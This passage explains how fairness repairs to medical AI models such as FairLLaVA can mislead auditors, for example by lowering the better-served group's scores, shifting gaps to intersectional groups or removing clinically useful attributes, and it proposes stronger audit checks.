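A gap can narrow because the text generated for the better-served group gets worse. In FairLLaVA's results by sex, average RadGraph-F1 fell by 1.3 points while the gap fell from 2.2 to 0.5. If the average counts both sexes equally, the score for the sex with the better reports fell by more than 2 points, and the other sex's score changed by between −0.4 and +0.1. To detect this, the auditor should run the old and new models on the same patients, publish each group's score under both models, and check that the worst-served group's score rose.

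A repair can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. FairLLaVA nearly halved the racial gap on RadGraph-F1, but the gap on GREEN grew, so a developer who reported only RadGraph-F1 would show only the improvement. The new audit should include at least one measure that the developer did not use in training or tuning, and radiologists should compare a sample of reports with the images.

A repair can also move the gap to a group nobody measured. In *Fairness at Every Intersection*, Sampath, Mohammad and Ramachandranpillai (2024) tested an existing repair on models that predict whether emergency patients will be admitted. The repair changes uncertain predictions to even out the groups. It lowered the share of patients predicted to be admitted from about 70% to 61% for both men and women, making the sexes exactly equal. For Asian women the share fell from 51% to 43%, and the ratio of the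 lowest intersectional group's share to the highest dropped from 0.71 to 0.68. An audit by sex alone would have missed this wider gap. The repaired model still identified every patient who was actually admitted, so the lower shares may only mean fewer false alarms.

Reducing the gap on one attribute can also widen the gap on another. When Bhosale and colleagues trained FairLLaVA to ignore only age, the age gap on RadGraph-F1 fell from 10.4 to 8.2 points with the other attributes fixed, while the racial gap rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The audit after a repair therefore needs to cover the full crossed table, plus attributes the repair did not target, such as insurance or preferred language. Results for small groups need confidence intervals here too, because retraining will shift their averages somewhat by chance.

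Finally, a repair can hide an attribute that the model needs. Lee and colleagues warn against simply masking demographic details because those details can be medically useful, as in the earlier pregnancy test example. Removing identity from hidden states carries a similar risk. When Bhosale and colleagues tried an older method that used a classifier trained in advance, the overall GREEN score dropped to 9.4, apparently because the model lost clinical knowledge along with the identity information.

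One check of FairLLaVA compared how often each finding appeared in the generated reports and in the radiologists' reports for each group. Most shares were close. The largest drop was in mentions of support devices for Asian patients, from 77.9% in the radiologists' reports to 70.1% in the generated ones, a difference of six patients out of 77. But the check covered only findings present in at least 70% of a group, so it could not show whether the model still mentioned mastectomies. Matching shares can also hide errors, because a finding that the model misses in ten reports and invents in ten others keeps the same share.

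A better check starts with clinicians listing the cases in which age, sex or race should change the text. The auditor runs those cases through the model before and after the repair and counts how many appropriate differences remain. For X-ray reports, the auditor should also compare precision and recall for findings that occur mainly in one group, even if they are so few that a radiologist has to check each one.
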